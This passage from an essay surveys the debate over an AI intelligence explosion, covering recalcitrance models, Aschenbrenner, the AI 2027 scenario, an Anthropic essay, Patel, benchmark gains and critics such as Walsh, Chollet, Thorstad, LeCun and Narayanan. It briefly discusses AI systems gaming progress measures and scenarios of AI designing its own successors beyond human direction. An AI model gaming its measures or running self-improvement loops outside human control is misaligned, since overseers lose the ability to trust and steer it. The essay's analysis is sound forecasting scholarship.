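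- Recalcitrance stays the same. Then dI/dt = cI, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- Recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI², which gives a hyperbola like von Foerster's, with infinite intelligence at a finite date.
- Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I. Then dI/dt = c, and intelligence grows in a straight line.

Falling recalcitrance corresponds to the accelerating case of the improvement loop, with the number of AI researchers in the place of I.

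Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades unlikely, and he gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A project might lack one crucial insight for years and then leap ahead after finding it. Once the right software existed, its owners could run it on far more hardware, and it could quickly absorb what people have written. The last two reasons are weaker now, because AI companies already fill enormous data centres and train their models on much of the world's public text.

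The formula is a definition, so no evidence could refute it. It also makes every obstacle look like a matter of degree. In its terms, a show-stopper would be recalcitrance so high that no available effort makes a difference, and only measurement can rule that out.

### The case since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his argument on measured trends. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by about another half, for a combined tenfold increase in effective compute every year. He expected this growth to produce another leap by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do an AI researcher's job, and said that this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

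Millions of automated researchers could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Aschenbrenner considered the bottlenecks, including scarce compute for experiments, the last few tasks that resist automation, and ideas that get harder to find. He argued that they would use up much of the extra labour but would not cancel the acceleration.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a similar course of events month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman programmer by March 2027. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher at about 50 times human speed. That equals the raw labour of 15 million people, but algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold because the copies don't have enough compute for their experiments. Superintelligence still arrives by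 the end of the year. Since the scenario already includes a large compute bottleneck, anyone who wants to refute it has to argue that the bottleneck would be even tighter.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chip factories and power grids don't keep up. The company considers this unlikely, since every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. In the second, AI does most AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly they find more efficient methods. Only this third future is an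 intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading into the second.

The essay's main argument against a stall is that most AI research is laborious, incremental work. Ideas as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. Anthropic says progress will accelerate and compound even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well.

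That last step is doubtful. If choosing directions makes up 5% of the work and stays at human speed, automating the other 95% can make the whole at most 20 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which the essay itself cites. A twentyfold gain would be huge, but it would happen only once. Progress could keep accelerating only if the human share kept shrinking.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgment may be improving. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the humans' choices. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time for a model from November 2025 and 64% for one from April 2026. But at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

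### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, came to this view recently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled that people who expected human-like AI soon were so enthusiastic about training on checkable tasks. He argued that if a machine that learns like a human were close, companies would not need to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

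AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they settled questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades. Patel attributes this progress to computers' ability to check the answers, which lets a model practise thousands of times and learn from what works. He argues that wherever this is possible, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research also allows this kind of practice, because researchers can measure, for example, how well a model trained with a new method predicts text it has never seen.

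The philosopher Toby Ord noted that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need this. Mathematicians value new concepts because they want to understand, whereas a company wants a method that works and can find one by searching tirelessly through half-promising ideas. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much each week as a human.

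Cindy Wu objected that finding measures of progress that a system cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposed measures that do not depend on any particular method, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

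His analogy is weaker on the cost of checking. Once a computer has verified a proof, the theorem is settled, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only conclusive test is a large training run. Anthropic met this problem when it gave a team of AI agents the open AI safety question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The strict definition of a verifiable task requires cheap checking, so it covers small experiments but not the largest ones.

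### Obstacles that fell

Several tests that researchers designed to be hard for AI stayed hard for less than two years. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data.

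| Test | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| CORE-Bench | About 20%, 2024 | Close to 100%, fifteen months later |

The ARC scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved the February result, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September results. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports that Astra scored 99.9% with memory-management software designed by OpenAI, but the lower figure is fairer for comparing models. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath figures, which come from slightly different sets of problems because the research institute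 Epoch AI corrected the test in June. The CORE-Bench figures come from Anthropic.

Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

The most famous result is the one that changed Patel's mind. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which it called a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved that it can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof allows a smooth outside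 force to act on the fluid, which two of the four official versions of the problem permit.

The claim has held up so far. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted a version of the proof written in code, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in it. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, announced a separate proof that needs no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number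 puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team has checked it yet.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced the same day is better supported. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations of Lean specialists certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

### Predictions that failed

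Kurzweil's record is mixed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it, and that by 2019 nearly all roads would have automated driving systems. Neither happened. In 2010 he graded his 147 predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about half of his predictions for 2019 false. Most people still type even though computers now transcribe speech very well, so the obstacle to dictation was only partly technical.

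*AI 2027* also overestimated early progress. When the AI Futures Project checked the scenario in early 2026, it found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours spent part of 2026 explaining why forecasts were getting longer, but he admits in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the evidence began to favor shorter ones just as he was finishing. He still lists AI's struggles to run a business among the year's results. In November, many forecasters shortened their timelines again after a report on Anthropic's internal progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but asks whether people should react so strongly to a few points on a graph.

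### From past obstacles to future ones

One idea contributed heavily to the results on all four tests in the table, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The idea was to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so that they learned to reason at length before replying. On the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, it overcame an obstacle that scale alone had not. GPT-3 scored 0% on that test in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although companies had increased the scale of their models enormously in between. OpenAI trained o3 this way, and it scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing power.

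The proofs of 2026 depended more on labour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how OpenAI ran nearly 100 agents on a related problem for about 50 hours, then about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The second half has no such earlier work to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

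Witten's distinction applies to AI research too. Millions of artificial researchers could quickly pursue a promising route that people already know, but the record is a much weaker guide where nobody knows one. Patel cites a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, finding even big ideas would depend partly on searching harder. But Douglas is judging with hindsight that researchers at the time didn't have.

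People also tend to remember the obstacles that were overcome. In the summer OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made headway for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 12 problems in all, its system is remarkably reliable. If it tried 1,000, the system nearly always fails, and each solution cost about $200,000 once the failures are counted, which is still cheap for a famous theorem. Similarly, only about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's agents produced in their September effort went into Navier–Stokes.

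Test designers add to the bias by choosing tasks that are short and easy to score. Much ordinary work takes a long time and is hard to score, so it never appears in a table of obstacles that AI has overcome. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

Forecasts avoid this problem because they are made in advance. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and AI-controlled robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

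## The view that some obstacles are show-stoppers

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but both expect machines to take over AI research eventually. Others think at least one obstacle will prevent a singularity. Some, such as Landgrebe and Smith, say machines will never have general intelligence. Others accept that machines may surpass people but deny that runaway progress will follow. The most modest critics say only that today's methods will not produce such machines soon, which, if true, would still rule out a singularity predicted for the near future.

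### The complexity brake

Kurzweil had based his date for the singularity largely on the growth of computing power. In "The Singularity Isn't Near," published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Paul Allen and the AI researcher Mark Greaves replied that running existing software faster would not produce a mind. That would take much better software, and they thought writing it required a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire. They argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

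AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible sources of the missing software: understanding the brain, copying it, and building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves had to show that all three would take too long. AI Impacts objects that they described the rate of progress only in words, so their article doesn't show whether slow progress would still be fast enough by 2045.

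Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the earlier essay. On software, Kurzweil pointed to a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Better processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. On the brain, Kurzweil argued that its design can't contain more information than the genes that specify it, which he put at about 25 million bytes after compression. He later called Allen's attitude "scientist's pessimism". Big Think reports that he meant scientists struggling with the next generation of a technology can't take a description of the tenth seriously.

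Grötschel's example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, though only for one kind of problem. The argument from the genome is weaker. The genome's size limits the length of the brain's instructions, but a short program can behave in ways that take decades to understand, and a brain also learns a great deal from experience.

Allen and Greaves thought that copying the brain would still require understanding it. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they wrote, would not be enough to simulate its flight. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that engineers need to understand a system only to know which details they can leave out. If they keep all the details, they can reproduce it without understanding it, as people do when they play a recorded song. But people who make recordings know which vibrations a listener can hear, whereas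 nobody knows which details of a neuron matter. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and decades later they still could not simulate all of its behaviour.

Building AI from scratch turned out to be the quick way. Engineers trained neural networks without any theory of cognition, and in 2026 those networks helped prove famous theorems. The complexity brake may well slow the scientific study of minds, but engineers didn't need the results of that study. To stop an intelligence explosion, the brake would have to slow research into training methods, which makes it a version of the argument that good ideas get harder to find.

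### Speed and diminishing returns

One of Walsh's arguments, taken from Vinge, is that a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Computers are much faster than brains, but human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

Results on the first ARC test fit this argument. Scale alone hardly raised scores, but o3, which was trained to reason at length, scored higher when given more computing power. Extra thinking helps a system that can use it well, so the argument has little force against a machine that can already do AI research. At 50 times human speed, such a machine would do a year's thinking in about a week.

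Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments is that the ability to do a task differs from the ability to get better at it. Neural networks learned to recognize speech, but this did not improve the algorithms that trained them. Human researchers improved those algorithms, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn, and average scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century.

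That was a fair description of AI when Walsh wrote. But designing learning algorithms is also a task, and a machine can become good at it as it can at others. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that used the company's Gemini models to propose and test programs, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gain is tiny, but Walsh saw no reason to expect gains of this kind.

Walsh also asks why growth should take off when machines pass human intelligence, since he sees nothing special about that level. The best answer is that once machines can do AI research as well as people and more cheaply, a company can have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The threshold is the level of skill that AI research requires, which needn't match human intelligence in general.

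His argument from diminishing returns is harder to answer. If each gain is half the previous one, a machine can improve itself forever without passing a fixed ceiling. Returns can also diminish without setting a ceiling. If the gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original level, their sum has no limit, but the machine needs more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start.

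The writer Ramez Naam has suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2, which by this rule takes 4 units of work. In the same time, the AI can do twice as much work, or 8 units, and design a successor with intelligence √8, or about 2.8. That machine designs one with intelligence 3.4, and intelligence eventually levels off at 4. This calculation assumes that each generation starts from scratch. If each builds on the last design instead, intelligence keeps rising by nearly the same amount per generation.

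Neither result is an explosion, but both depend on the exponent being 2. With an exponent of 1, machines that build on earlier designs improve exponentially, and with an exponent below 1, their growth rate itself rises. An exponent below 1 is equivalent to returns to research effort, r, above 1. Walsh observes that most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then hit great difficulties, which is a reason to suspect a high exponent but doesn't establish its value.

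The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined each of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018). He reached similar conclusions but considered a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and later designed the first ARC test, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He denied that general intelligence exists. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems, so he reasoned that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems. Human intelligence is specialized for human life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Chollet also claimed that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence. On this view, a machine can't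 become arbitrarily intelligent in isolation.

Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future and nobody could learn anything. In the real world, some methods work on far more problems than others. Yudkowsky uses the prediction of coin tosses as an example:

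- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50% and learns the bias of any coin.
- A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the tosses are heads.

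The no-free-lunch argument fails because each method is more general than the one before it, even though none works in every possible world. Human intelligence, for example, is general enough to work on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived.

On culture, MIRI replies that children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could manage without them. The absence of such brains doesn't show that they are impossible. Human players learn Go from a tradition built up over centuries, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached a far higher level in three days by playing against itself, without training on human games.

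Go is an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can store all the rules and simulate a game perfectly at almost no cost, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. An AI researcher has no such simulator for training a large model and must pay for every experiment. Chollet's other claim, that self-improving systems meet friction, is stronger here. As a system improves, its slowest steps and its dependence on the outside world can offset a growing share of the gains.

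Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already treated this as an open question. It identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from using its gains to improve itself. Yudkowsky took some encouragement from human evolution, because the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, which would be surprising if the benefits of a better brain shrank quickly. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and larger brains may have helped mainly in competition with other people. In that case, their growth is weak evidence about the returns to research.

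### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to arguments that lead readers to treat a possible technology as a fact. In *If and Then*, a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, he described sentences that begin with a mere possibility and end with a consequence that seems to demand attention now. An example would be "If machines learn to improve themselves, then we must prepare for superintelligence."

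In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) made a related charge, that believers in the singularity extrapolate trends without asking what might change them. He also doubted that technical progress was accelerating. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. During her lifetime, electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer arrived, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%.

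Readers of the article replied with long lists of newer inventions. One made the better point that past acceleration would be evidence for a singularity but isn't necessary for one. Nordmann's example of his grandmother counts against Kurzweil's school, but not against Good's feedback loop, which could begin after a century of slow progress because it depends on what machines can do once they design machines.

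Nordmann's example of a bad extrapolation was a forecast about brain-machine interfaces. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through such a device in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected the devices to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that they were ignoring the great concentration each bit required, and that removing this limit would take much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The forecast for 2020 failed. But in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. Recording attempted speech avoided the concentration problem without requiring a general theory of thought.

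A conditional argument can still justify preparation, in proportion to how likely its condition is. Nordmann's criticism applies to people who forget to estimate that probability. Chalmers at least makes the condition explicit by attaching "absent defeaters" to each of his premises.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad offers the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a fundamental break in history. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth.

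This requires extraordinary growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most advocates therefore assume something faster than an exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and has grown a thousandfold before 18 months are up. Thorstad points out that a period of rapid growth can't show that the growth will last, and gives world population as an example. He has five reasons for doubt:

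1. Sustained growth of this kind is implausible from the start, so it needs exceptionally strong evidence. Showing that it is physically possible isn't enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Research resembles fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back: the easy ones go first. The difficulty lies in the pond, so a better fisherman will meet it too.
3. Bottlenecks limit the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. Making nine tenths of an algorithm's steps instantaneous would speed it up only tenfold.
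4. Energy, money and the laws of physics constrain hardware. Engineers may get around these limits, but growth is likely to slow while they do so.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

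These reasons place a burden of proof on defenders of the explosion hypothesis, without ruling an explosion out. Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met that burden.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportional gains is the comparison of Turing with an average person. This is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportional through many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed couldn't design anything.

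Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some describe plausible improvements, such as simplified brain emulations, more training data and more hardware, but give no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained enough. For example, a machine might read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has gained only so much from it. Other reasons, such as the idea that one missing insight could produce superintelligence, restate the hope without evidence. Finally, Bostrom misreads history by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. The semiconductor industry needed a vast increase in research effort to keep up that pace.

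This criticism of the 2010 and 2014 arguments is convincing. It is less clear whether the five reasons also defeat later arguments. The second reason shows that a given amount of research will achieve less over time, but AI labour may grow faster than the difficulty of research, as in the accelerating case of the improvement loop. Thorstad mentions that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing productivity.

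The fifth reason depends on how people measure performance. Chess and Go players use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points of difference between players multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Walsh noticed the general problem that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear on a logarithmic scale.

Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure that does show exponential gains. One is now available: the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which by Clark's figures grew more than 1,400-fold between 2022 and 2026. However, by Aschenbrenner's estimate of effective compute, the resources behind AI would have grown about 10,000-fold over the same four years. If both figures are roughly right, performance has grown exponentially but has still lagged behind its inputs, as Thorstad claims.

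Thorstad's definition of an explosion also matters. His example of a bottleneck allows at most a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of AI research into one. That comes close to an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but falls far short of Thorstad's definition. He writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his example supports only the claim that a bottleneck would limit its speed until someone automates the remaining tenth of the work.

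### Whether language models are the wrong road

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks that today's AI systems use. He expects human-level AI eventually but believes that language models won't lead to it. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach.

One of LeCun's reasons is that errors accumulate as a language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1% and the answer is 500 tokens long, that probability is below 1%.

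A further reason, LeCun argues, is that text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world by looking at it. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He wants machines to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data. Such a model predicts the consequences of an action in outline, so that a machine can compare several plans before it acts.

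The formula for errors has held up poorly because it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which models trained to reason at length often do. OpenAI's agents, for example, controlled errors in their Navier–Stokes work well enough for the result to pass Lean's checks. Lean caught errors that the models might have missed, but engineers can add a checker wherever one exists. LeCun also underestimated what models can learn from text. In 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

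His defenders can point out that the systems of 2026 are no longer plain language models, because companies have added trial-and-error training, tools and images. But the companies added these without abandoning language models, which suggests that the approach was incomplete rather than wrong.

LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks that involve the physical world or whose results are slow to check. His comparison with teenage drivers concerns how much experience a learner needs, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't address. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He said that language models imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they don't keep learning while they work.

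ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this, and Astra's success on it counts against the view that such models can't learn in new situations. OpenAI's memory software raised the score much further, so the model may have seemed unable to learn partly because it had trouble keeping track of what it had already found out. But the test uses short games with clear rules, which are very different from months of work in a job.

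LeCun's obstacle could be real without stopping an intelligence explosion, because most AI research takes place on computers. It would matter if good research judgment depended on the understanding that he says text can't provide. He also proposes a way around the obstacle and is trying to build it, so he is describing a show-stopper for language models but an engineering challenge for AI as a whole.

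### How much each critic claims

Each kind of claim calls for different evidence to refute it.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will never match people | Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith | A machine that does every kind of intellectual work as well as people, including work unlike its training |
| Machines may match or surpass people, but progress will not explode | Walsh, Chollet, Thorstad | AI progress that keeps accelerating through many generations of machines |
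| Human-level AI will not come soon, or not from present methods | Allen and Greaves, LeCun, Sutton | A system built on a language model that takes over the work of AI researchers within a few years |

Nordmann doesn't fit any of the rows, because he argues that believers haven't made their case and offers no forecast. Thorstad mainly argues the same thing, but he also thinks that the singularity hypothesis is false.

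The critics cannot simply combine their arguments into one stronger case, because some of their premises conflict. Walsh predicts the superhuman machines that Landgrebe and Smith consider impossible. Allen and Greaves thought that better software would first require a science of cognition, whereas LeCun expects to reach human-level AI by training a different kind of network.

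## The view that obstacles set the pace, and how researchers divide

Walsh expects machines to surpass people without runaway growth. Other writers have developed this into a distinct view, that obstacles keep AI progress from becoming explosive but don't stop it. On this view, machines may outdo people in most fields and change the world a great deal without a singularity.

### The Naam–Dvorsky debate

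In a 2014 debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky was convinced that a machine superintelligence would eventually come. Ramez Naam agreed that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but thought enthusiasts greatly underestimated the difficulty. He said that most work in AI had nothing to do with general reasoning, which was true then but no longer is.

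Naam also disliked the word "singularity" because of its mathematical meaning. He said a machine twice as intelligent as a person could not suddenly make itself infinitely intelligent. Dvorsky answered that nobody claimed it could. He meant a rapid rise to a very high level, which he thought a growing population of narrow but powerful expert systems could produce.

Naam replied that nature generally makes fast takeoffs difficult. Like Walsh and Thorstad after him, he pointed to problems where far more computing power brings little progress. In drug development, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Naam added that corporations are already a kind of semi-autonomous superhuman intelligence working to increase their own abilities, and they have not taken off.

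These comparisons are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look. Much of the cost of a new drug comes from human trials, which have no counterpart in AI research. And a corporation can't copy its best engineers or run them at ten times their normal speed, but it could do both with an AI that does research.

By the end, both men wanted more specific terms. Naam still holds his view. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but calculates that the improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

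### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the view its best-known form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their outline, which Stephens reproduces in *AI as Normal Technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

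In this argument, technological change happens in stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with language models. Invention produces the models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people and organizations adapt to it. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Electricity followed this pattern. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades because many bottlenecks lie between a capability and its impact.

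The view therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers persuaded by their disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood the view.

Narayanan acknowledges that an intelligence explosion could still undermine the argument. In a conference lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude leads, he explained why he doubts that a discontinuity is close. He wrote that people were conflating several different things. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process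 without making faster progress. Faster progress, in turn, need not amount to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not amount to an explosion.

Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software moderately faster, the benefit to users is unclear, and companies still need engineers. A year earlier, people had expected AI-written code to increase output enormously and make engineers obsolete. He expects AI research to go the same way, with machines taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

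The argument from slow diffusion is weakest inside an AI company. As Chan and colleagues note, a company that invents a better model can use it for research almost immediately. Narayanan's case against an explosion therefore depends on the work between the tasks. He doesn't estimate how much of this work there is or how fast it might shrink, and he accepts that AI's current weaknesses in creativity and judgment may soon disappear.

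He also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that regulators should focus on research loops that run without people. If regulators banned such loops, the bottleneck would persist by human choice, which Chalmers would count as a defeater.

### Whether an explosion would make much difference

Economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, observed in July 2026 that AI had become extremely capable while life stayed much the same. People still drove to work and sat in front of computers, employment had not been significantly disrupted, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

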